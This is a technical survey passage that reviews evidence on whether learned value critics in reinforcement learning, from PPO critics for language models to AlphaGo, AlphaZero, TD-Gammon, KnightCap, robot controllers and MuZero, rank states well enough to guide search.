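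Search works better in most real games. *Research Re* (2024) notes that several studies found a strong link between deeper search and better play, and that minimax does poorly when the values of parent and child positions are not strongly correlated. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010) that the effects were worst when a game had many available moves and little similarity between nearby positions, and the evaluator gave few distinct scores. The problem was not widespread in real games, although it did appear in some parts of chess and some versions of Kalah. It can also occur without an opponent, and *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) discusses it for a single agent looking for a route.

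Similarity between nearby positions makes siblings harder for a critic to tell apart, but it also makes mistakes less harmful and helps prevent errors from growing with depth. A critic that gives almost every sibling the same score, however, resembles an evaluator with few distinct scores.

It also matters where in the tree the evaluator can recognize a win. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluators. Deeper search made the program's decisions worse with the evaluator that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognized them at various levels.

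Some language-model critics seem to recognize mistakes late. In preliminary experiments with PPO, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the critic's estimate did not fall at the step containing an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting whether the final answer will be correct, rather than whether the current step is. That explanation is incomplete, because if the error made a wrong answer likely, the true value fell at that step and the critic missed it. A one-step search would miss it too, but a search deep enough to reach the contradiction might not.

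### Critics that could not pick the best next step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested ranking directly. They used PPO to train language models on mathematics problems, with a separate network as the critic. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. For a seven-billion-parameter model, they estimated true values as Li and colleagues did, with 256 completions of each partial solution. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest.

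A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

This was a demanding test because the five candidates were often nearly tied. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. Even with 256 completions, the estimate of a step's true value has a standard error of up to 0.03, so luck would sometimes have determined which step appeared best. But their own method, VinePPO, which replaces the critic with the average result of a few fresh completions (nine by default), consistently found the best step with high accuracy. Its success with such rough estimates suggests that many of the gaps were large enough for a good critic to detect.

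The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorized early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalized poorly to the more varied steps that follow. A search that looked ahead would therefore rely on the critic where it was least accurate. The model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps when VinePPO's estimates replaced the critic's.

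### What later work repaired

Since the VinePPO result in 2024, researchers have found several faults in how people trained such critics. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identified two of them in models that write long chains of reasoning. Developers often initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned a different task from predicting the value of a partial response. They also bootstrapped with λ below 1, which dilutes the final reward. With λ = 0.95, that reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 positions from the end.

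The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on responses from the fixed initial policy before reinforcement learning begins. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets while allowing a lower λ for the actor. VC-PPO clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on mathematics, programming and science questions, and *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes. In later tests in *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, VAPO did better than PPO with one actor and slightly worse with another.

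Shan and colleagues also adopted both changes but found them insufficient. They argue that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation because it has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. In their experiments, these critics had similar errors at sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and results varied sharply with the random seed. Their *generative critic* writes out its reasoning about the partial solution, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its accuracy improved with size. The table shows how often each kind of critic picked the best of several candidate steps.

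| Candidates | Random guess | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both critics beat chance, the generative critic by a wider margin. This is progress on ranking, but it gives limited support to the idea of a ready-made evaluator. The generative critic needs a long written computation for every score, which would be hard for a search inside a network to reuse. If it works out how a solution might continue, it may also be doing some planning, so it would not be an example of a value estimate that forms before planning.

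Liang and colleagues improved ranking by usually giving their critic two labeled attempts at the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, alongside the partial solution. Near the end of a response, the critic scored successful attempts above failed ones about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary PPO critic. When it picked the most promising of several partial solutions, its accuracy was about 50% on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 15% for the PPO critic. These candidates came from separate attempts at a problem, so they may have been easier to distinguish than siblings in a search tree.

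Without the labels, the average test score of a four-billion-parameter actor fell from 50.3% to 44.1%, close to PPO's 43.5%. The labels would be missing at deployment, like the privileged information in *Le Critique*.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed the form of the critic instead. Their critic outputs one number per token, and a fixed function converts the running total into a probability of success. Each new number therefore represents a change in the odds. Wang and colleagues also tested whether critics could tell if the true value had risen or fallen between successive points in a response. An ordinary critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint of training and 45.9% at the last. It got even large changes wrong. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

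With the actor held fixed, the cumulative critic was right about whether a step helped in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. When critic and actor trained together, it led by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. The average mathematics score of an eight-billion-parameter actor rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9%. The test compared successive points along one response, so it did not directly measure how well the critic ranks siblings. Still, the results suggest that a critic can become much more useful for training while remaining only slightly better than chance at judging whether a step helped.

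## The AlphaGo line: value networks trained by regression, then searched over

Language-model critics are often poor at picking the best next step, but board-game programs have searched successfully with learned value estimates since the 1990s. The closest match to the critic proposal is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in October 2015 became the first to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network to predict the results of games played without search, and only then using it in a search.

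### Training the value network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a typical position offers around 250 legal moves. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict experts' next moves, using 30 million positions from human games. It was right 57% of the time. They also trained a simpler policy for *rollouts*, which are games played out quickly to the end. This policy was right 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

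Next they copied the network that imitated humans and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and policy-gradient updates made the moves in won games more likely. After a day of training, it won more than 80% of its games against the original, with neither using search.

The value network, trained last, was a separate network with similar layers but a single number as its output. It learned by regression on games that the stronger policy played against itself. Training reduced (z − v(s))², where z is the game's final result and v(s) is the network's prediction for position s. This is the critic's loss with the full return as the target. The policy was fixed by then, so unlike an ordinary critic, the value network did not have to keep up with an improving player.

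AlphaGo's value estimate therefore existed before the search that used it, with two qualifications. The network's inputs included the result of a small hand-written search for ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. The later version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 learned its value estimates from fast games that AlphaGo played with search.

### One position from each game

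Silver and colleagues first tried to train the value network on the human games. The data contained about 29 million positions from only 160,000 games, so roughly 180 positions shared each result. Because successive positions differ by a single stone and have the same target, the network memorized how particular games ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on the test data.

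To fix this, they generated 30 million games of self-play and kept one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on the test data, even though training went through the data about 53 times. The new games also came from different players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of taking one position per game. But the explanation fits Li and colleagues' later finding that critics for language models were more accurate when trained at only a few widely spaced points in each response. Ordinary actor-critic training uses every step of an episode, as the failed version did, but it keeps collecting new episodes.

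The method of generating those games matters even more for search. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The human-imitating policy played the first U − 1 moves, the program chose move U uniformly at random from the legal moves, and the stronger policy played both sides for the rest of the game. The training set kept only the position immediately after the random move and the final result.

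The stronger policy might almost never have reached that position. With 250 legal moves, a move that the policy would play once in 10,000 tries is picked at random once in 250, or 40 times as often. The label is still correct for the stronger policy, because that policy played every later move. The value network therefore learned from the kind of unusual sibling states that a search has to score.

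Silver and colleagues write that they added the random move to make the data more diverse, and they do not report how well AlphaGo would have played without it. Still, the random move makes AlphaGo weaker evidence for the critic proposal, because an ordinary critic learns from the positions its actor reaches, without a random move inserted before each one.

### A baseline and an evaluator

Silver and colleagues first trained the stronger policy with a baseline of zero. They then ran the whole training procedure again with the same value network as the baseline, which improved performance slightly.

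So one network can do both jobs, but DeepMind went in the opposite order from the proposal. It built the network to evaluate positions in a search, then found that the network also worked as a baseline. This is the easier direction because a baseline can tolerate large errors, so we can't infer how well a network trained only as a baseline would have worked in the search.

Silver and colleagues also found that a value network trained on the reinforcement-learning policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the human-imitating policy's games. This makes sense if a stronger policy's values are closer to those under optimal play, which the search needs. But the human-imitating policy was better at suggesting which moves to search, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement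 learning concentrates on the single best one.

If that explanation is right, it would affect internal search too. An actor trained by reinforcement learning might have a good evaluator but still propose too few alternatives for it to compare.

### What the value network added to the search

AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

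Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a)/(1 + N(s,a))

Here P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The bonus u steers the search toward plausible moves at first and shrinks as they receive more visits. When a simulation reaches a *leaf*, a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's prediction and the result of one rollout. Q(s,a) is the average score of the leaves reached through that move. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

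Silver and colleagues removed parts of this system and had the resulting programs play one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The programs in the last column used a simple policy based on handcrafted features instead of the policy network.

| How the program scored leaves | With the policy network | Without it |
|---|---|---|
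| Value network and rollouts | 2890 | 2077 |
| Rollouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |
| No search | 1517 | not applicable |

The policy network was rated 1517 choosing moves alone and 2177 combined with a search that used only the value network. This 660-point gain is the paper's best evidence that a value estimate learned without search can rank positions well enough to improve play. The combined program was stronger than every other Go program in the tournament.

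Some of the gain may have come from knowledge rather than search. The value network was trained on games played by the stronger policy, while the program without search used the policy that imitated humans. The stronger policy won 80% of its games against the human-imitating one, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so search probably contributed most, but not all, of the 660-point gain.

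The value network predicted the results of human games more accurately than the average of 100 rollouts by the fast policy did. Yet when both programs had the policy network, the one that evaluated positions only with rollouts was 239 points stronger than the one that used only the value network, and it won 61% of their games against each other. This may be another case where accurate prediction did not ensure good ranking, but the two programs also divided their hardware differently, so one may have searched more positions than the other. Without the policy network, the program that used the value network was stronger.

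Combining the value network with rollouts worked far better than using either alone. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network estimates the result if strong players finished the game, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game finished by weak players. Because a rollout reaches the end of a game, it can also reveal a win or loss that the value network has missed. A search that relied entirely on a critic would lack this check unless it searched to the end of the game.

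### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's successor learned without human games or rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network with two outputs: a list of move probabilities p and a value v. The network starts with random weights. The program then plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations of tree search before each move, and trains the network to reduce

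l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the familiar regression on the result. In the second, πₐ is the probability the search gave move a, based on how often it visited that move, so training makes the network's move probabilities resemble the search's. The last term discourages large weights.

AlphaGo Zero used search to choose the moves in the games that produced the outcomes z, so its value output learns to predict how a game will end if both players search, and it improves together with the search that uses it. This solves a problem with AlphaGo's value network, which predicted the results of a policy weaker than the final program. But it also means that AlphaGo Zero is not evidence that an evaluator formed before search did.

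The start of training is a partial exception. A search guided by random weights provides almost no information about a position unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the correct score. The network's first useful values must therefore have come from nearly random play. This suggests a crude evaluator can be enough to start the process, although the researchers did not measure how good it was at that stage.

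After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. When it skipped the search and played the move its policy gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the distributed version of the original AlphaGo, which did search. The 2,130-point difference measures the effect of the whole search, including a perfect world model and the policy's move suggestions. The tournament did not include a version that searched with a worse evaluator, so these ratings don't show how much the evaluator contributed.

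Silver and colleagues also tested whether the policy and value should share a network. They trained four versions on the same 2 million games from an earlier run, combining shared or separate networks with the old or new type of layers. Sharing made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it made the values more accurate and added about 600 points to the program's rating. Part of the benefit was speed, because one network can produce both outputs in a single pass. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that training on both tasks pushed the network toward features useful for both.

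A similar benefit appeared on the human games that had caused overfitting in AlphaGo. A shared network, trained with the value loss at a hundredth of its usual weight, had an error of 0.177 on the training data and 0.185 on the test data. The old value network's test error was twice as large. Learning to predict moves seems to reduce how much a network memorizes results. This is encouraging for critics that share layers with an actor, though it does not show that the actor uses the value.

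AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used the same loss but allowed for draws. It also updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it beat the old one. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A learned evaluator can evidently support very strong play from a search of far fewer positions, although Silver and colleagues attribute much of this to the network focusing the search on promising moves. AlphaZero's values also came from games played with search, so it has the same limitation as AlphaGo Zero.

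### Values from a player that imitates search

Expert Iteration, which another group developed independently, falls between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A tree search (the expert) finds good moves, and a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them. The expert then uses the apprentice to search better.

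Anthony and colleagues wanted to add a value network but estimated that it would need more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting. Playing that many games with full search would have taken too much computation. They instead had the apprentice, which does not search, play on from about 550,000 positions, and trained the network to predict who won. The expert then used the network's values at the leaves of its search tree, alongside rollouts. Its play improved substantially, and programs trained with values soon outperformed programs trained for the same time without them.

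This is further evidence that values from a player that does not search can help a search. However, the apprentice had learned its moves from an expert that did search, so its games reflected earlier planning, unlike those of an actor trained without any planning. In comparing the two methods, Anthony and colleagues presume that values from games played with search are more accurate, and that AlphaGo Zero's much larger computing budget made the extra computation worthwhile.

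### Backgammon and chess before AlphaGo

The idea of training an evaluator first and searching more deeply later is much older. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro trained a network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon at the level of the best humans. It learned from games against itself, using temporal-difference updates. *TDLeaf(lambda)* reports that the original program looked only one *ply* (one move by one player) ahead. Later versions searched to three ply and played significantly better.

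TD-Gammon's network also guided move selection, though, so it was not a pure critic. As Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver explain in *KnightCap*, the program chose each move by scoring every position it could reach and picking the best. It therefore tended to play into positions it overrated and learn from the results, whereas a critic that never chooses actions depends on the actor to reach the positions it overrates.

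Baxter and colleagues tested whether an evaluator needs special training for deeper search. They used LGammon, a program similar to TD-Gammon, with a network trained on 270,000 games by ordinary temporal-difference updates. Searching two ply instead of one improved it by 0.25 points per game, a significant difference in backgammon. They then trained two copies for another 50,000 games with methods designed for deeper search. In matches of 1,600 games, with both sides searching two ply, neither copy was significantly better than the original, so ordinary training had already made the evaluator about as good for two-ply search as the specialized methods could.

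Chess gave a different result. KnightCap, their chess program, scored positions with a weighted sum of features, starting with weights for the pieces and zeros for everything else. Their method, TDLeaf, trains the weights on positions that the search reaches:

1. From each position in a game, the program runs a minimax search and finds the line of play that is best for both sides.
2. It takes the leaf at the end of that line.
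3. It applies temporal-difference updates to the sequence of leaves, so that each leaf's score moves toward the scores of later ones.

KnightCap's rating rose from 1650 to 2110 over 308 games on an internet chess server. In a second run, the program still used search to choose its moves but applied the updates to the positions that occurred in the game, and its rating rose by only about 200 points over 300 games. TreeStrap, a later chess method that the AlphaGo Zero paper cites, also used the program's search to train its evaluator.

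Baxter and colleagues attribute TDLeaf's advantage to the difference between the positions that occur in a game and those at the leaves of a search. For example, a strong player rarely leaves a queen undefended, but a search constantly has to score positions with an undefended queen. The experiment suggests that an evaluator can work much better in a search if it learns from the positions that the search will score. It does not compare an evaluator trained with search to one trained without it, because both versions of KnightCap used search during training.

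This mattered in chess and not in backgammon for several possible reasons. KnightCap searched 5 to 10 ply ahead, so its leaves were further from the positions in the game. Values in backgammon also change fairly smoothly from one position to the next, and the dice force players into a wide variety of positions. AlphaGo's random move added some of that variety to Go, whose rules don't provide it.

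### How search can improve a mediocre ranking

AlphaGo's gain of 660 points shows that its search chose better moves than its policy did, but not that the value network could have ranked those moves correctly by itself. The tournament had no program that just moved to the position the value network rated highest, and AlphaGo's search does two things that make an imperfect evaluator more useful.

It averages the scores of many leaves. Suppose the errors on individual leaves have standard deviation σ and any two leaves below the same move have errors with correlation ρ. The average over n leaves then has an error with standard deviation

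σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and siblings 0.02 apart in value, the critic ranked the siblings correctly about 56% of the time. If the search averages 100 leaves below each sibling, the errors are independent and the true gap is the same, it ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. If the errors below each sibling have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 58%. Silver and colleagues reduce one source of shared error by randomly rotating or reflecting each position before the value network scores it, so the search averages over different orientations of the board.

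AlphaGo chooses the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value because, as Silver and colleagues note, this is less sensitive to outliers. The search can still visit a badly overrated position, but it then examines the position's continuations, and their scores can lower the average.

An internal search may not have these advantages. It must fit all its evaluations into the computation a network performs before each action, and a search that scores only a few imagined states cannot average out the critic's errors. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a critic can rank states well enough for a large external search, given perfect rules and training data that cover unusual moves. A small learned search would probably need a critic that ranks sibling states better.

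None of these programs tests whether a learned search can access or recruit an evaluator, because people wrote the code that connects the two. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy and value outputs share most of their layers, but the policy output does not receive the final value. The search code reads both outputs and compares the moves. Training the policy to imitate the search might lead the shared layers to compare the values of different moves internally, since the search's choices depend on those values, but Elo ratings cannot show whether this happens.

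## Adding search to critics that were trained without it

AlphaGo's designers trained its value network for use in search. A closer test of the critic proposal is to take a value estimate that developed without search, add a search program that uses it, and measure whether the system performs better. Researchers have tried this with language models, robots and games, and the gains range from very large to none. Like the AlphaGo results, these experiments are evidence about ranking but not about recruitment.

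### A language model's discarded critic

PPO trains a critic alongside a language model, and developers usually discard the critic afterwards. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it as the evaluator in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method they call PPO-MCTS.

Text suits search well. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Appending the token gives the next state exactly, so the search has a perfect world model without having to learn one. PPO also trains the critic at every position in a response, which includes unfinished text. The critic predicts the reward for the finished text minus a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model.

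The search works much like AlphaGo's. Before writing each token, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, which repeatedly take the token with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·p(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

where p(a|s) is the policy's probability for the token, N counts visits, s′ is the text with the token added, and c is a constant. Only the tokens that the policy considers most likely become branches, and the critic alone scores each new text, without rollouts.

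Liu and colleagues had to change the standard algorithm in three ways:

- Programs for Go can use the average value of the next position as Q(s,a), because the only reward comes at the end. Here every token carries a penalty, so the program uses r + γV(s′).
- Standard search gives untried moves a value of zero. These critics can output values in the tens, and in early experiments this suppressed exploration so badly that the search just followed the policy's favorite tokens. Untried tokens now start with the value of the text they extend.
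- The search can't continue past the token that ends a text, since the critic's output there is meaningless.

They tested four tasks: continuing a negative prompt positively or a positive one negatively (sentiment steering), avoiding toxic text, writing a statement of background knowledge that helps another model answer a question, and replying helpfully and harmlessly as a chatbot.

| Task | Simulations per token | Measure | PPO alone | With search |
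|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 50 | Texts with the desired sentiment | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Negative sentiment | 50 | Texts with the desired sentiment | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Low toxicity | 20 | Highest toxicity in 25 samples, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Background knowledge | 10 | Gain in question-answering accuracy | 3.62 points | 4.04 points |
| Chatbot | 20 | Average score from the reward model | 1.718 | 1.753 |

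Human raters mostly agreed with the automatic scores. In paired comparisons, they preferred the search's text to PPO's by 22 percentage points for positive sentiment and 18 for negative sentiment. They judged the search's text less toxic in 27% of pairs and PPO's in 19%. Search raised the chatbot's win rate by 5 percentage points. But when the goal was negative sentiment, raters found PPO's text more fluent (44% to 34%) and more relevant to the prompt (50% to 30%), qualities that the critic was not measuring.

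Part of the impressive gain on sentiment came from stopping PPO early. When Liu and colleagues extended the policy's training from 100 steps to 500, it reached 75.5% on positive sentiment and 83.6% on negative without any search. The extra training gave about two-thirds as much improvement as PPO-MCTS. With 50 simulations per token, PPO-MCTS takes roughly 100 times as long as ordinary generation, before savings from reusing parts of the tree.

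They also tested the critic's role as evaluator by replacing it with the reward model, the classifier that supplied the reward during PPO training. On positive sentiment, this search reached 81.0%, so a different evaluator could supply most of the gain, although the critic did better than the model that defined the reward. In the chatbot task, searching with the reward model gave an average score of 1.700, slightly worse than not searching. The reward model normally scores finished texts, whereas the critic has learned what this particular policy tends to do with unfinished ones.

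When the critic chose among 50 complete continuations of each prompt, its choice had positive sentiment 51.5% of the time, no better than picking at random. This may be because PPO trains the critic only on unfinished texts, so its estimates for finished texts are never trained to match the reward.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Reasoning models provide less evidence about leftover critics, because many developers now use methods such as GRPO that never train one. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) argue that going without a critic loses something useful at test time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, sampled many solutions to each test problem, and used the critic to choose between them. This worked, and it worked best when they averaged the critic's estimates over the whole solution instead of taking the last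 one.

The paper's own method did better. It trains the language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, using solutions already generated during reinforcement learning. The probability of "Yes" becomes the solution's score, and the method adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer. With 512 samples per problem, accuracy on MATH-500 was 4% higher than for a model that judged its solutions without this training. The method also needed up to 32 times less computation.

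This judge differs from a critic in that it learns from complete solutions with known results and plays no part in computing advantages. Sareen and colleagues also tried something more like a critic, a separate output head on the policy network that learned to predict correctness by regression or classification. Models with this head were worse at both solving problems and judging solutions.

The experiment also does not test search over steps, where the candidates are probably harder to tell apart than finished solutions. VinePPO's finding that critics were close to chance at choosing among next steps therefore still stands for models of this kind.

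### Search with a robot's critic

Robot control offers a cleaner case of reusing a critic. In *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*, Mishani, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a simulated seven-joint arm using soft actor-critic (SAC), then reused both the actor and the critic in a search called PACHS.

The rewards are negative costs, so the critic's output, with its sign reversed, estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal after an action. The actor proposes a batch of actions in each state it reaches, and PACHS gives each one the priority

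f(s,a) = g(s) + w·Q(s,a)

where g(s) is the cost of getting to s, Q(s,a) is the estimated remaining cost, and w is a weight. It takes the action with the lowest f from anywhere in the tree, runs it in a physics simulator, and adds the resulting state. If a promising route gets stuck, an action from an earlier state will eventually have the lowest f, and the search returns there.

An action-value critic helps because it scores an action before the simulator has run it, and simulation is the slow part. In a task where the arm had to reach into a shelf without hitting anything, PACHS and an older search with a hand-written heuristic both succeeded in all 100 tests. For the same number of expanded states, PACHS simulated about a tenth as many actions as the older search.

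The other tasks involved pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. The table shows success rates when the robot had three seconds to plan, carried out at most ten actions, and then planned again. The "parallel attempts" method runs many simulations of the policy and restarts those that fail, without using the critic.

| Task | Single attempt | Parallel attempts | PACHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 90% | 87% | 100% |
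| Random target | 22% | 80% | 98% |
| New obstacles | 10% | 21% | 37% |

Much of the improvement on random targets came from trying the policy several times in simulation. The remaining 18 points are a better measure of what the critic and backtracking added. With a budget of 100,000 simulated actions and no replanning, PACHS solved 57% of the obstacle tests, compared with 37% for parallel attempts and 7% for a single attempt.

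Mishani and colleagues had trained the agent without obstacles, so its critic could not have learned to avoid them. The simulator detected collisions, which let the search explore elsewhere. An evaluator may therefore be useful in situations it wasn't trained on if the world model supplies the missing information. A SAC critic is also better suited to this role than a baseline, because training already uses it to distinguish the actor's good actions from its bad ones.

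*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to Octo, a robot policy that had none. Octo learned by imitating demonstrations, and it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. An earlier method, VLAPS, combined Octo with tree search but chose branches using only the policy's preferences and visit counts. Ren and colleagues froze Octo and trained a small network on its last-layer activity to predict returns. The target for each state was 0.99 raised to the number of decisions remaining if the episode succeeded, and zero if it failed. All the training episodes came from Octo acting without search.

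They then added the predicted value of each resulting state to VLAPS's selection rule and left everything else alone. This isolates the evaluator's contribution better than any of the other experiments here. Averaged over five sets of tasks with 100 episodes each, the success rates were:

| Method | Up to 10 minutes of search per episode | Up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Search without values (VLAPS) | 87.4% | 88.4% |
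| Search with values (V-VLAPS) | 87.4% | 91.6% |

Octo alone succeeded 60.2% of the time, so search helped a great deal, but the value estimate added little or nothing. If the episodes were independent, the 3.2-point gap in the second column would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The largest gain was on a set of object-moving tasks, from 87% to 93%. Ren and colleagues did not test a randomly initialized value network, which would have helped show whether the gains came from what the network had learned.

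Their analysis of failures is more informative. On the three hardest object-moving tasks, 13 of the 15 failures under the ten-minute limit happened because the search ran out of time before the robot's first movement. The estimated values of the candidate states in those cases all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide the search. Ren and colleagues explain that the states were still far from completing the task, but distance alone cannot explain such low values, because a success 100 decisions away would still give a target of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Values this close to zero probably mean that Octo would nearly always fail from those states without search. The estimates may therefore have been accurate for Octo but useless for finding the rare branch that succeeds.

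### Games with hidden information

In Go, both players see the whole board. In games with hidden cards or ships, a position's value also depends on what each player believes about the other, so the single number from an ordinary critic isn't enough for a sound search.

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) introduces SePoT, which trains an additional critic alongside a policy-gradient method called Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD). The critic learns only from the games that RNaD already plays, with no search during training. For each state, it predicts one player's return against several variations of the opponent's policy. When the search reaches its depth limit, it assumes that the opponent will choose the variation that is worst for the searching player. This guards against plans that work only if the opponent behaves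 as expected.

The critic's input includes both players' hidden information, which neither player has in full during a game. The search therefore lists every arrangement consistent with what both players have seen and uses the critic to evaluate each one. This can make a critic with privileged information usable if there are few enough arrangements to list. SePoT searches only when there are fewer than a set number, either 25,000 or 100,000, and otherwise follows the policy network.

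In Battleships, players take turns guessing where the opponent's hidden ships are. After three days of training, RNaD's policy still made obvious mistakes. In one late position on a 5-by-5 board, only five squares were sensible targets, yet the policy aimed at them less than 45% of the time. On that board size, the policy with search, using the larger limit, earned an average reward of 0.835 per game against the policy alone. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this is a win rate of about 92%. The average was 0.421 on a 7-by-7 board and 0.065 on a 3-by-3 board. In three versions of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for points, it was 0.014 to 0.035. Kubíček and colleagues attribute the difference to how often search could run, because most positions in Goofspiel had too many possibilities to search.

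In a small version of Goofspiel, searching two or three actions ahead made the policy less exploitable than searching one action ahead or not searching at all. Exploitability is the amount an ideal opponent could gain by knowing the player's strategy.

These results support the claim that regression on games played without search can train a useful evaluator. But Kubíček and colleagues designed their critic for search from the start instead of using RNaD's existing value output. In hidden-information games, then, the critic that training already produces may lack what search needs.

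### When search barely helps

Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) report the clearest negative result in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*. They trained agents by Q-learning, which learns Q(s,a) from experience and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The agents stacked blocks to reach a point in the air or to cover obstacles, with up to tens of thousands of possible actions in each state. Adding Monte Carlo tree search with a perfect simulator after training produced only "small gains in performance, if any."

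A simpler task gave the same result without a neural network. The agent had to cross a chain of 11 states, each with 100 possible actions, many of which ended the episode. After 500 episodes of learning with a table of values, search at test time did not help substantially. Q-learning was slow to find a solution, so its table gave the search little useful information. A small search also cannot try 100 actions in every state.

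A second problem appeared when the agent also used search during training. Suppose the agent estimates one action's value at 0.9 when it is really 0.2, and correctly estimates another's at 0.6. The search looks ahead, finds that the first action is bad, and chooses the second. Because the agent never takes the first action, ordinary training never corrects the 0.9. Later, when a search from an earlier state reaches this one and stops, it uses the highest estimate, 0.9, as the state's value. The correct value is 0.6, so the search overestimates every plan that leads there.

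Agents trained this way did much worse when the researchers removed the search. On some tasks they also did worse when given more search than they had during training. Hamrick and colleagues' method, SAVE, fixes this by also training the Q-function to match the values the search calculates, including those for actions the agent rejects. SAVE outperformed the other agents on all the block-stacking tasks.

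Continued training may therefore not repair a critic's errors. Playing an overrated action corrects its value, but if a search is good enough to reject the action, the error can remain. Ordinary actor-critic training has nothing like SAVE's extra loss to correct such errors. If an internal search began to use the critic, the training data might gradually include too few bad options for the critic to score them accurately.

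In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go, and scaled scores from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero. Searching at test time added only 7.4 points compared with following the policy network. Only Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly.

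Raising the search budget to 625 simulations per move did not fix this and lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned world model built up. Replacing that model with the real simulator improved scores by a median of only about 2 points over ordinary MuZero.

These small gains are weaker evidence against the critic proposal than they appear, because MuZero trains its policy to imitate its search. By the end of training, the policy already contains much of what the search would find. Without search at test time, a version that barely looked ahead in training scored 46.7, while one that used full search throughout training scored 90.3. The policies that improved most with added search, in Battleships and robot control, were never trained to imitate a search.

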